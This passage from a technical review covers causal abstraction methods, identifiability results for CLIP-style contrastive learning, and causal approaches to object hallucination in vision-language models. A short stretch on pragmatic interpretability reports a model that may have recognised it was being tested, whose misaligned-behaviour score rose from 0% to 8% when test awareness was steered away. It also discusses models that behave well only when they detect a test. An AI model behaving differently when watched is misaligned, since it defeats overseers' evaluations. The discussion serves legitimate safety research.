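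Such excesses are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they changed only the objective at the last state before the output, to target the effect of switching the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Their remedy is to compare a learned direction with copying the whole activation, which requires no training. If copying has no effect at a site where the direction has a large one, the claim that the model uses the direction needs independent evidence.

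### Alignments that are too flexible

DAS uses a rotation, which assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this assumption, almost any network can be aligned with almost any algorithm for the same task.

The theorem assumes that different inputs always give different activations in every layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network solves the task. It also has two technical conditions, that the set of inputs is countable and that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Roughly, because different inputs give different activations, an activation identifies its input, and a complicated enough map can compute any variable the algorithm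 might use. Because every output is reachable, the map can also send each swapped combination to some activation that produces the required answer. The map, rather than the network, therefore computes the algorithm's variables, and the network serves as little more than a lookup table.

This problem also occurs in experiments. Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as alignment maps and tested Pythia models on the task with the two names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet the maps reached near-perfect interchange accuracy on models of every size when their weights were random and they had learned nothing.

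Restricting the map to rotations mostly prevents this. For the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy with a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability. But linearity alone is not a reliable safeguard. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had seen something similar in random networks, where DAS did no better than chance until the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

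The other reason is that the restriction is justified only to the extent that the linear representation hypothesis holds. If a model stores a variable along a curve, a linear search will miss it and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks have them. This is some evidence that such variables are rare in pretrained language models, but researchers who search mainly with linear tools would be unlikely to find one.

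Testing a map on new material restricts it without requiring it to be linear. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, the flexible map failed, apparently because it had memorised how to handle particular names and had not found a variable for sentence structure. An untrained network with the same architecture is also a useful control, because an alignment that works equally well there is not evidence of anything training produced. Neither check is a proof, and Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how complex a map may be, advising instead that this be decided case by case. Some restriction is needed, as in nonlinear ICA, where an unrestricted function can make any data fit.

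### Is success on a task enough?

These difficulties raise the question of whether developers need to know which variables a model uses. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models. They now choose problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. Nanda's summary on the forum version of the post recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's chain of thought, and designing new methods only when these have failed.

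Researchers can learn from a steering vector without proving that it is the model's own variable. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on a test of misaligned behaviour, which was suspicious because the model might have noticed that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the score rose to 8%, so 0% was probably too low.

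Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic criterion still depends on identifiability, which it was meant to avoid. They argue that success on a proxy is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed when the data changed because the training data had not determined which features should carry over.

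The reply seems logically sound. The 8% figure is more believable than 0% only if the vector removed the suspicion of being tested and didn't simply make the model less careful. Comparing the vector with unrelated vectors of the same size would help show which happened, and that comparison is a causal control whatever one calls it. The review raises a related worry, that the post gives no way to notice when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal.

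But the reply doesn't show that developers need the theorems of causal representation learning. Varied testing, which Nanda and colleagues favour, can also rule out rival explanations. Identifiability theorems have assumptions that nobody can fully check in a large model, and a guarantee has not always meant better results. In the steering experiments described earlier, sparse shift autoencoders were less selective than TopK autoencoders, which have no comparable guarantee. Joshi and colleagues concede that no one has yet shown that their framework predicts failures. They also accept that how strong a guarantee needs to be depends on the task.

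The disagreement therefore matters most where good proxies are hard to build. For a filter that blocks toxic replies, a developer can collect thousands of realistic cases and measure how well it works. Proxy tasks are less informative about a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, because every proxy task is itself a test. In that case, the developer has more reason to ask which variables produce the good behaviour and to run the controls needed to find out.

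## What do paired images and captions reveal about shared factors?

Finding out which variables a trained model uses takes a lot of work, so it would help to know in advance which factors its training data can determine. Much of the training data for models that handle images consists of captioned photographs. A photograph and its caption describe the same scene, so they act as two views of the same latent factors. Such pairs can identify the factors they share as a block (see the discussion of identifiability). OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released in 2021, learns from such pairs, and many vision-language models reuse its image encoder.

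### How CLIP learns from pairs

CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, each of which outputs a vector of length 1. Training takes a batch of pairs and, for each image xᵢ with caption tᵢ, reduces

−log [exp(f(xᵢ)·g(tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(f(xᵢ)·g(tⱼ)/τ)]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. This is a multiple-choice test in which the model has to pick the right caption for the image. A matching term makes it pick the right image for each caption. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count.

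Suppose a batch contains four photographs, of a red kettle in a kitchen, a red kettle in a garden, and a blue kettle in each place. The captions mention only the colour, so they can't distinguish two kettles of the same colour, and the average loss can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. Let the caption vectors be (1, 0) for red and (−1, 0) for blue. If each image vector equals its caption vector, the loss at temperature τ = 1 is 0.82. If the image encoder also represents the background, using vectors such as (1, 1)/√2, the similarities shrink from ±1 to ±0.71 and the loss rises to 0.91. At τ = 0.1, however, both losses are 0.693. In this example, representing the background never lowers the loss, and at a low temperature it barely raises it.

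### What both views determine

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, divide the latent factors into three groups. Content is always the same for the image and the caption. Style affects both but may differ between them. Private factors, such as the camera angle or the phrasing, affect only one. The theorem uses an idealised loss, which approximates a contrastive loss with very large batches:

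average of ‖f(x) − g(t)‖ − ½[H(f(x)) + H(g(t))]

Here H is the entropy, which is larger when the vectors are more spread out. Each encoder outputs n numbers between 0 and 1, where n is the number of content factors. The theorem is that encoders minimising this loss recover the content as a block.

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when every image has exactly the same vector as its caption and the vectors fill the n-dimensional cube evenly. If f depended on the camera angle, changing the angle would change f(x) but not g(t), and the two would no longer match. Likewise, the encoders can't depend on style, because style can change in the caption without changing in the image. They can therefore depend only on content, and they need all n content factors to fill n dimensions. The proof allows content factors to depend on one another and to influence style.

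With more than n coordinates, the argument fails. Vectors that depend only on content would then lie on a thin surface inside the cube and have an entropy of minus infinity, so the idealised loss would favour filling the spare coordinates with private details. The real loss seems less prone to this. Daunhawer and colleagues tested it on computer-generated scenes with captions that always gave an object's shape and rough position. The image encoder mostly discarded the object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, however many coordinates it had.

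Daunhawer and colleagues treated the object's colour as style, because the caption took its colour word from a randomly chosen palette. Encoders with enough coordinates still encoded the colour. A classifier could also identify from the encodings which of five phrasings a caption used, with 48–80% accuracy, although phrasing varied only in the text. They attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous factors.

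### Captions that never mention the background

Real captions omit some factors altogether and sometimes misstate others, as when the caption for a black cat calls it red. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models both problems. Under the idealised loss, omission and misstatement have the same effect. If the encoders have one coordinate for each factor that captions always describe correctly, their output depends only on those factors.

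If CLIP were trained on captions that describe kettles but never their surroundings, it would give a kettle the same vector in a kitchen as in a garden. A classifier using these vectors could not learn to recognise outdoor scenes, and training CLIP on more captions of the same kind would not help. However, if the kettles people took camping were mostly blue, a kettle's colour would give a clue about the background, even though the encoder did not represent the background.

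The guarantee is a little weaker than the one in the 2023 theorem. The vectors distinguish each state of the retained factors from nearby states, but two very different states could still have the same vector. Cai and colleagues also point out that the idealised loss and the real one may have different minimisers.

They tested the theory on photographs of real objects with known factors, using captions they generated themselves. At first the captions gave only the object's colour. Later versions added its shape, its size, the camera height and finally the background colour. Classifiers generally predicted a factor well from the image vectors if the captions mentioned it, and poorly otherwise.

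The results for wrong descriptions are harder to apply to real captions. In theory, a factor that captions misstate one time in a thousand is lost as completely as one they never mention, because the vectors in each pair must match exactly. The experiment replaced the true value with a random one 90% of the time, so it did not test occasional errors. An encoder with spare coordinates would probably keep a factor that captions usually get right, as Daunhawer and colleagues' encoders kept colour.

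Leaving some factors out of captions can also help. If most photographs of broken kettles in a training set come from a repair shop, a classifier that uses background information may learn to recognise the workbench, then fail on customers' photographs. Training the encoder on captions that never mention backgrounds would make this shortcut harder to learn. Cai and colleagues simulated a similar case with ten factors, where the label depended on the first five and the distribution of the last two changed at test time. Suitable omissions improved accuracy on the changed data. But describing more factors gave better predictions when the distribution stayed the same, so omission helps only if developers know which factors are likely to change, and the makers of a general-purpose model rarely do.

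Cai and colleagues searched real captions from LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs. On average, each colour appeared in 2.16% of captions, each object in 1.63%, and each type of photo editing in 0.01%. Two CLIP models trained on this dataset recognised animals and objects better than emotions or personality traits, which captions rarely mention. This fits the theory, but emotions and traits are also harder to see in a photograph.

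Keeping information that captions omit requires another training signal. *Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026) splits each embedding into a shared part, trained with a contrastive loss, and a private part, trained to reconstruct whatever the shared part cannot. The paper's identifiability theorem covers only the shared part. In a retrieval test, the shared vectors retrieved adversarial captions 2.5 to 3.4 times less often than a version of CLIP with fine-tuned final layers did.

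### When each caption mentions something different

Captions of the same image can mention different factors. *SmartCLIP*, by Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), allows for this, whereas Cai and colleagues' theorem assumes that all captions mention the same factors. In one of *SmartCLIP*'s examples, a photograph of a teddy bear has one caption that mentions the bear and a pen and another that mentions the bear and a chair. An image vector that must match both captions exactly can represent only the bear.

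SmartCLIP adds a small network that reads the caption t and outputs a mask m(t), a list of zeros and ones. Training then compares the caption's vector with

f(x) ⊙ m(t)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the comparison ignores every coordinate with a zero in the mask. A penalty on the number of ones encourages the mask to select only what the caption needs. The image vector can therefore represent the pen and the chair as well as the bear.

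The theorem guarantees that the model recovers the block of factors behind each caption, along with any union or intersection of these blocks. The two captions above share only the bear, so the model can isolate the bear even if no caption mentions it alone. The theorem does not cover differences between blocks, so these two captions are not enough to isolate the pen. Adding a caption about a pen and a chair would let the model isolate both, since it shares only the pen with the first caption and only the chair with the second.

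The theorem also requires that any mask can occur with any content. This can't be literally true, because no accurate caption describes a bear's shape when the picture has no bear. Xie and colleagues suggest limiting the theorem to relevant combinations or collecting more varied captions for each image.

They fine-tuned CLIP on about a million images with long captions. The table compares the resulting model with the original CLIP and with Long-CLIP, an earlier model fine-tuned for long captions. The retrieval rows give the percentage of searches in which the correct match came first, and the last two rows give classification accuracy.

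| Test | CLIP | Long-CLIP | SmartCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (short captions), image to caption | 56.1 | 62.8 | 66.0 |
| COCO, caption to image | 35.4 | 46.3 | 48.5 |
| Urban1k (long captions), image to caption | 68.7 | 82.7 | 93.0 |
| Urban1k, caption to image | 52.8 | 86.1 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet (mostly one-word class names) | 75.3 | 72.9 | 72.5 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 50.2 | 48.9 | 52.4 |

SmartCLIP is clearly better at retrieval, but retrieval doesn't show whether the model has separated the concepts. The ImageNet result is slight evidence that it hasn't, since one-word class names should suit a model that isolates single concepts, though Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to fine-tuning on long captions. A more relevant test varied the number of captions per image. Going from one to five improved retrieval on another set of short captions by two to three percentage points, both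 from images to captions and from captions to images, as one would expect if overlapping captions help to separate concepts.

### From a block to single factors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond DAGs*, try to recover individual factors. They also question whether a single causal graph can describe web data. Some captions describe an existing photograph, while other images were made from text, so the causal direction between image and text varies from pair to pair. Their "latent partial causal model" has one set of factors for the image, zₓ, and another for the text, zₜ, joined by an undirected link, which means only that the two sets are related.

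In the main version, zₓ is spread evenly over a sphere, and the text factors tend to lie close to the image factors:

p(zₜ | zₓ) ∝ exp(k zₜ·zₓ)

The contrastive loss has the same form, with the encoders' vectors in place of the factors. If the temperature matches k, the dot product of two learned vectors at the optimum equals that of the true factors. A map of the sphere that preserves all dot products must be a rotation or reflection, so f(x) = Azₓ for an orthogonal matrix A. In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear regression recovered the factors with an R² of 0.995. When the simulations broke the assumptions in various ways, R² was at least 0.885.

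Liu and colleagues propose undoing the rotation with ICA, but this conflicts with their own theorem. An even distribution over a sphere looks the same after any rotation, like the round cloud of Gaussian factors described earlier, so ICA would have no basis for choosing one set of axes over another. If ICA finds meaningful axes in real CLIP vectors, those vectors cannot have the distribution the theorem assumes.

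Their second theorem avoids this problem by assuming the factors lie in a box, whose corners show where the axes are, and recovers the factors up to order and scale. But the theorem also requires the encoder's outputs to lie in a box, and CLIP's outputs lie on a sphere. Liu and colleagues argue that a small region of the sphere is close enough to flat, and apply principal component analysis before ICA.

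To test the idea, they took CLIP's vectors for face photographs from the CelebA dataset, applied ICA, and trained a decoder to turn the results back into images. They then changed one coordinate at a time to see how the reconstructed face changed, and report finding 16 attributes. The result is suggestive, given that nobody had trained CLIP to separate attributes, but it relies on people judging by eye whether only one attribute has changed.

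ICA also helped classifiers trained on two labelled images per ImageNet class. For the most accurate of the four CLIP models, applying both steps raised accuracy from 45.0% to 46.6% on ImageNet, and from 32.5% to 37.1% on average across four altered versions of it. However, the ICA algorithm also rescales the data to equal variance in every direction, which could help with so few examples even if the axes were meaningless. The main comparison does not include rescaling alone.

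A more recent theorem covers several types of data that each depend on only some of the factors. Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, give an example in which an MRI scan and a blood test both reflect inflammation, while a genetic test reflects other factors. They prove that one can recover every factor separately, including those that affect only one data type, if the causal links between factors are sparse enough and each data type has a counterpart with which it shares no factors, directly or through a third type.

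An image and its caption cannot meet this condition by themselves, because each has only the other as a possible counterpart. Benhamza and colleagues still tested their method on Daunhawer and colleagues' image and text dataset, although the results don't test the theorem. The method's scores were reasonable, with an MCC of 0.81 and an R² of 0.50, against 0.82 and 0.46 for the best earlier method.

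### Why CLIP confuses who is what

CLIP often ignores how the words in a caption fit together, so it may fail to distinguish "a white cat and a black dog" from "a white dog and a black cat". Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, look for the cause in the training objective. They model a caption as a sequence of tokens, each depending on the shared factors and on earlier tokens, and prove that contrastive training can still recover the shared block.

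They then argue that some text encoders, which they call "pseudo-optimal", reach the same minimum loss but cannot detect certain changes to a caption. The changes are swapping two concepts, replacing one ("on the grass" becomes "under the grass") and adding one ("flowers" becomes "no flowers"). For swaps, they start with captions that mean the same thing, such as "a white cat and a black dog" and "a black dog and a white cat". Any good encoder gives these the same vector, but a pseudo-optimal encoder also gives that vector to mixtures of the two, including "a white dog and a black cat".

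But such an encoder can reach the minimum only if the training data lack the mixed caption. If the data contained both scenes with their correct captions, one vector could not match both images, so the loss would be higher. The theorems are best read as a claim about gaps in the data. Few batches contain both a white cat with a black dog and a white dog with a black cat, so a bag of words is nearly always enough to pick the right caption.

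This reading also explains why it helps to add altered captions to the training data as wrong answers. Chen and colleagues measured how well a classifier can distinguish the vectors of original and altered captions, on a scale that normally runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 2 (perfectly). The score was about 1 without altered captions in training and about 1.9 with them. They take the lower score as a sign of pseudo-optimal encoders. But on the usual definition, a score of 1 means 75% accuracy, so the vectors reflect the changes, though not reliably.

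Altering captions twice, to make harder wrong answers, brought further gains. Averaged over seven types of change, accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 2.9 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. (These averages come from the published scores for each type, which do not always agree with the published overall averages.)

### From CLIP to models that write about images

Captioned photographs meet some of the theorems' assumptions fairly well. Images and text come from different processes, and the block results allow the shared factors to be correlated, as they nearly always are. Other assumptions fail. A caption rarely specifies a factor exactly, because words are discrete and a word like "red" covers many shades. Probably no factor appears in every caption. If so, the block of always-shared content is empty, and the 2023 theorem, read strictly, guarantees nothing about web data.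 SmartCLIP's masks deal with this last problem most directly.

Even a perfect guarantee for CLIP would provide little information about a generative vision-language model. Many of these models reuse CLIP's image encoder but take its separate vectors for patches of the image as input, whereas the theorems apply to the single image vector used in the contrastive loss. A factor missing from that single vector could still be present in the patch vectors.

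Next-token prediction also differs from training on image and caption pairs in what the pairs share. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) treats the start of a text and its continuation as a pair. Both halves share the author's wording and style, so keeping information about phrasing helps predict the continuation, while training on image and caption pairs would discard it. The paper presents this comparison as a heuristic, not a theorem.

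*iLens* (2026) tested 14 vision-capable models and found that their early visual representations contained concept information that the linear methods it tried could not readily recover. A guarantee that CLIP's output is linear in the factors may therefore no longer apply once a language model processes the image.

In *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide the closest link so far between these theorems and generative models. They prove that one can recover the factors a data type shares with others from separate sets of pairs, without examples that contain all the types, provided that the types it is paired with jointly reveal all of those factors. They used this idea to add 3D shapes and touch to Qwen3-Omni, which already handled text, images, audio and video, without changing the original model. The theorem covers the representation space that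 the new encoders share with the old ones. It doesn't establish whether the language model will use the shared factors when it writes an answer, so it can't rule out hallucinated objects.

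## Can causal separation reduce hallucination in vision-language models?

Object hallucination means reporting an object that isn't in the image, such as chairs around a table that has none. Two common tests for it are CHAIR and POPE. CHAIR compares the objects named in a model's captions with those that people have marked in the image. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines its sentence-level score, CHAIR-s, as the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in this image?" Its adversarial version uses questions about absent objects that often appear with the ones present.

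The usual explanation is that tables and chairs occur together in the training data, so the model treats a table as evidence of chairs. In line with this, *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports that models recognise an object's absence more reliably when the object is random than when it usually accompanies something in the picture. The answers to many ordinary questions are also easy to guess without the image. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models averaged over 95% on a set of normal questions after the researchers replaced the images with noise.

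In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation by using an image generator to replace one object in a photograph with an unlikely one, such as a bear in place of a skier. They made 1,387 edited images from 757 photographs. Nine models were 1.8 to 8.1 percentage points less accurate on a remaining object (here, the skis) when the object that usually appears with it had been replaced. Context therefore affects recognition, unless flaws in the editing explain the drop.

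The effect on hallucination was usually smaller. After the edit, models should stop reporting absent objects that normally accompany the one removed. Accuracy on these objects rose by less than 3 points for seven of the nine models, but by 10.2 points for Kimi-VL. Most gains may be small because the rest of the scene still suggests the absent objects. *HII-DPO* (2026) calls this scene-conditioned hallucination. For example, a kitchen can suggest a sink even after someone has edited the sink out.

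### Clusters after the projector

In *Causal-LLaVA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of hallucination in LLaVA, an open model with a frozen CLIP image encoder and a trained projector. They averaged the visual representations of each object category and plotted the averages. The averages for "dining table" and the ten objects that most often appear with it showed little clustering after the image encoder but formed a tight cluster after the projector. The cluster persisted into the middle layers of the language model, loosened around layer 30, and was still visible at layer 40, the last. Plots for "car" looked similar. Hu and colleagues conclude that training on biased data entangles the representations of objects that occur together, and that this leads to hallucination.

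The plots are a good reason to examine the projector, but they don't show that the clusters cause hallucinations. Tables and chairs are also similar kinds of object, which might be enough to bring their representations together. And two representations can be close but easy to tell apart. If a table is represented by (1, 0.1) and a chair by (1, −0.1), the vectors are almost parallel, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them.

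The model may already have the information it needs. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on LLaVA-1.5 to detect whether the object in a POPE question was present. The probes could do this from layer 8 onwards, while the model's mistaken "yes" became readable only around layer 12. For at least some errors, the model seems to represent the relevant factor separably but fail to use it.

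### Backdoor adjustment

Hu and colleagues treat co-occurrence as confounding and base their remedy on backdoor adjustment, a standard way to estimate the effect of an intervention from observational data. Suppose the type of scene z is a confounder that affects both whether a picture contains a table (x) and whether its caption mentions chairs (y). This creates a "backdoor path" x ← z → y. Ordinary conditioning gives

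p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

while backdoor adjustment replaces the last term with the overall frequency of each scene:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z)

Say that captions of pictures with tables mention chairs with probability 0.8 in dining scenes and 0.2 elsewhere. If 90% of the pictures with tables are dining scenes, but only 30% of all pictures are, then

p(chairs | table) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

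p(chairs | do(table)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The second number is the mention rate expected if someone put tables into scenes at random. It is correct only if the scene is the sole common cause and tables occur in every type of scene.

For a caption, the probability of chairs should be near 1 if the photograph shows them and near 0 if it doesn't, whatever the scene, and neither number provides that. Adjustment might stop a model from inferring chairs from the table, but the model still needs evidence from the part of the image where the chairs would be.

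### How Causal-LLaVA approximates the adjustment

Causal-LLaVA treats object categories, instead of scenes, as the confounders. Hu and colleagues build a "confounder dictionary" D, whose entries are the average representations of each category after the projector. They estimate these averages from 5,000 training samples, using an ordinary model trained for a tenth of one pass through the data.

Averaging predictions over every confounder would take a lot of computation, so they average the confounders first and make one prediction from the result. In the table example, the corresponding approximation gives 0.36 instead of 0.38, so the error from this step can be fairly small.

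They then compute the average by cross-attention, which compares the image features f with every dictionary entry and gives more weight to the closest matches. The new projector outputs

original projector(f) + softmax(f(DWₖ)ᵀ/√σ) DWᵥWₒ

where Wₖ, Wᵥ and Wₒ are learned matrices and σ is the size of the hidden state. The last layer of the language model receives two similar terms, one with a visual dictionary and one with a textual dictionary.

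This last step conflicts with the adjustment. In the backdoor formula, the weights p(z) must be the same for every image, so the average confounder would be a constant vector. Hu and colleagues say in their appendix that they condition on the hidden state to avoid this. But weights that depend on the image act as p(z | x), which the adjustment was supposed to replace. In the table example, using them gives 0.74 again. The module may still be useful, but the backdoor formula doesn't explain why.

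The causal graph is also an assumption, and it fits neither a running network nor the training data. It has arrows from the confounders to both the final hidden state and the next word. In a running network, the final hidden state alone determines the probabilities of the next word, so observing that state and setting it give the same prediction, and there is no confounding to remove. In the training data, the scene influences the words of the caption, but those words existed before the model read them, so the hidden state did not cause them.

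### Large and small gains

The table shows the change from each original model to its causal version. MME perception is a broad test of recognising what is in an image, and recall is the percentage of the images' objects that the captions mention.

| Base model | POPE random | POPE adversarial | MME perception | CHAIR-s | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, LLaMA-2-7B | +1.02 | +0.27 | 714 → 757 | 33.0 → 30.9 | 65.6 → 65.9 |
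| LLaVA, LLaMA-2-13B | +0.94 | +0.74 | 711 → 872 | 30.3 → 28.2 | 65.9 → 66.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | +0.84 | +0.34 | 1509 → 1522 | 52.1 → 51.4 | 79.4 → 79.9 |

The paper emphasises the 22.6% rise in MME perception on the 13B model. Without the method, that model scored slightly lower than the 7B one, which suggests that it was an unusually weak baseline. On LLaVA-1.5, a better model, the rise was 0.9%, and about seven fewer captions in every thousand contained a hallucination. The scores have no error bars, so differences this small could be due to chance.

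For the older models, Hu and colleagues also doubled the batch size and halved the learning rate in the causal version's first training phase, so some of the gain may come from these changes. Hu and colleagues kept the default settings for LLaVA-1.5, where the gains in MME perception and CHAIR-s were smallest, but LLaVA-1.5 is also a stronger model with less room for improvement.

On POPE, the method helped all three models less on the adversarial questions than on questions about random objects. This result is harder to reconcile with the causal account. If the method breaks the link between objects that occur together, it should help most on the adversarial questions, which ask about such objects.

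Recall at least shows that the causal models did not lower CHAIR-s by naming fewer objects. One rejected variant of the module did lower it that way, scoring 16.1 compared with 29.5 for the unmodified model in the same test. It mentioned only 17.5% of the objects present, and about a quarter of the objects it mentioned were absent.

### Removing one direction

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, leave the model's weights alone and learn a single direction v in its activations. They record the activation x at the last token of a question and split it into a part along v and a remainder r:

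x = (x·v)v + r

One small network uses the part along v to predict whether the model's answer is correct, and a second network, the adversary, uses the remainder r to predict the same thing. Training adjusts v to improve the first network's predictions and worsen the adversary's, so that information about errors collects along v. Every direction has a remainder perpendicular to it, so the word "orthogonal" adds little, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality alone doesn't ensure disentanglement.

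When the model generates text, the method computes two versions of the activation z:

z⁺ = z − γ(z·v)v

z⁻ = z + γ(z·v)v

With γ = 1, z⁺ has no component along v and z⁻ has twice the original component. The final token scores are (1 + β) times those from z⁺ minus β times those from z⁻. This is a form of contrastive decoding, which pushes the output away from the predictions of a version more prone to hallucination. The table compares the full method with a simpler variant that uses only z⁺.

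| Model | POPE, original | POPE, z⁺ only | POPE, full | CHAIR-s, original | CHAIR-s, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.5 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.0 | 92.5 | 94.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.1 | 88.6 | 91.4 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

The POPE gains are much larger than Causal-LLaVA's. The simpler version achieves most of them and adds only about 10% to the running time, while the full method more than doubles it. CHAIR-s scores are not comparable across papers. Unmodified LLaVA-1.5 scores 15.3 here, 29.6 in Tan and colleagues' tests and 52.1 in Hu and colleagues', probably because the prompts and caption lengths differ.

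However, the method needs labelled answers. For each hallucination benchmark, Cheng and colleagues fitted a direction, v, to a random 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 20%. POPE asks several questions about each image, so the same images probably appear in both parts. The labels also record any wrong answer, including a failure to notice a chair that is present, so v could be a direction for errors in general. Cheng and colleagues' description of v as "hallucination-correlated" is therefore accurate.

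The evidence on transfer is mixed. The direction learned from POPE raised LLaVA-1.5's score on a test of reading text in images from 16.8 to 27.2. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign of a general bias towards language over vision. But directions learned from errors about objects, attributes and relations each helped mainly with their own type of error, which suggests several separate biases.

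The contrastive step needs particular care because Bendre and colleagues found that the corrections made by three earlier kinds of contrastive decoding were almost unrelated to whether the model was hallucinating. On POPE, adding the same constant to the preference for "yes" on every question gave 86.9% accuracy. This was higher than the accuracy of all three methods and the 85.5% from greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token). When they captioned images with LLaVA-1.5, random noise of matching size did at least as well as the two methods they compared it with, and greedy decoding did better than all of these.

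They did not test Cheng and colleagues' method. A constant shift probably couldn't produce a gain of 6.4 points, and removing v without contrast already gives 4.5 points. But comparing the method with a constant shift and with random directions would show how much of the gain depends on v.

### Simpler explanations for similar gains

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, also blame the projector, but they don't use a causal graph. They argue that it pushes image tokens too far into the region of activation space that text occupies. To correct this, they find the main directions of variation among text embeddings and subtract them from the image tokens. In pictures of a dining table without the objects usually found with it, such as cups and bottles, this cut hallucinations of those objects by more than half on average. CHAIR-s on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 52.8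 to 45.6, a far larger drop than Causal-LLaVA's. The method requires no retraining and adds no parameters. Recall also fell, from 77.9 to 75.1, so part of the drop in CHAIR-s may come from naming fewer objects.

Tan and colleagues use causal terms to describe a method that relies on an object detector. In their graph, the model's belief about which objects are present is a confounder between the text so far and the next word. They obtain this belief from a detector that takes only the image as input, fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 to use it, and push the output away from the original model's predictions during decoding. CHAIR-s fell from 29.6 to 5.3. It was 18.1 with the same fine-tuning and decoding but no detector, and 10.8 with the detector but ordinary decoding, so the detector and the decoding method both contributed.

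Another of their results suggests that the detector matters more than the causal reasoning, at least on POPE. Putting the detector's output in the prompt, without fine-tuning, gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 85.8 on the adversarial questions, compared with 81.2 for the full method. Tan and colleagues say the simpler version is more sensitive to the detector's mistakes.

### Testing the word "causal"

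The papers assume different causal graphs. Hu and colleagues treat object features as confounders of the hidden state and the next word, whereas *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) treats visual and language "priors" as confounders of the model's attention. A lower hallucination rate can't show which graph is right, because a method may work for reasons its graph leaves out.

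*HaloProbe* (2026) presents a better-supported case of confounding. Models' attention to the image seems to differ between mentions of real objects and mentions of hallucinated ones. But captions repeat some objects, and attention also differs between first and later mentions, so repetition is a confounder, and one that can be counted. When the researchers compared real and hallucinated objects separately for first and later mentions, the gap largely disappeared.

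The entries in Causal-LLaVA's dictionary are less well defined. An average over many pictures of tables may include features of the objects that usually surround them, such as chairs. The method also doesn't use any of the conditions that make factors identifiable, such as several environments or pairs that differ in only a few factors. Its representations are "disentangled" only in the sense that their points lie farther apart in a plot, and no theorem guarantees that it recovers separate factors for tables and chairs.

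The simplest alternative explanation is that the new modules help because they add parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, each new matrix has about 17 million weights. Hu and colleagues' ablations remove a module or change its matrices, but never replace it with an equally large module with no causal rationale. One could test this explanation by filling the dictionary with random vectors of the same size and training both versions with identical settings and several random seeds. If the random dictionary worked as well, the class averages would not be the reason for the gain.

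Another control would use the weights the backdoor formula requires, which are the same for every image. If performance dropped, the benefit would depend on the part of the module that departs from the formula. *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the formula in work on sentiment, humour and sarcasm. The researchers combine what they take to be an example's causal features with "shortcut" features drawn at random from other examples, and train the model to give the same answer. A similar scheme for captions would pair the features of a table with randomly chosen surroundings.

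If the entry for "chair" stops the model from inferring chairs from a table, the causal account also predicts that deleting that entry should bring back hallucinated chairs but not hallucinated cups. Edited photographs like those in *Causal-HalBench* would be a suitable test, with chairs removed from half of the dining scenes. A successful method should reduce mentions of chairs in those scenes without changing how often it mentions them in the other half, and the reduction should be larger than with the random dictionary.

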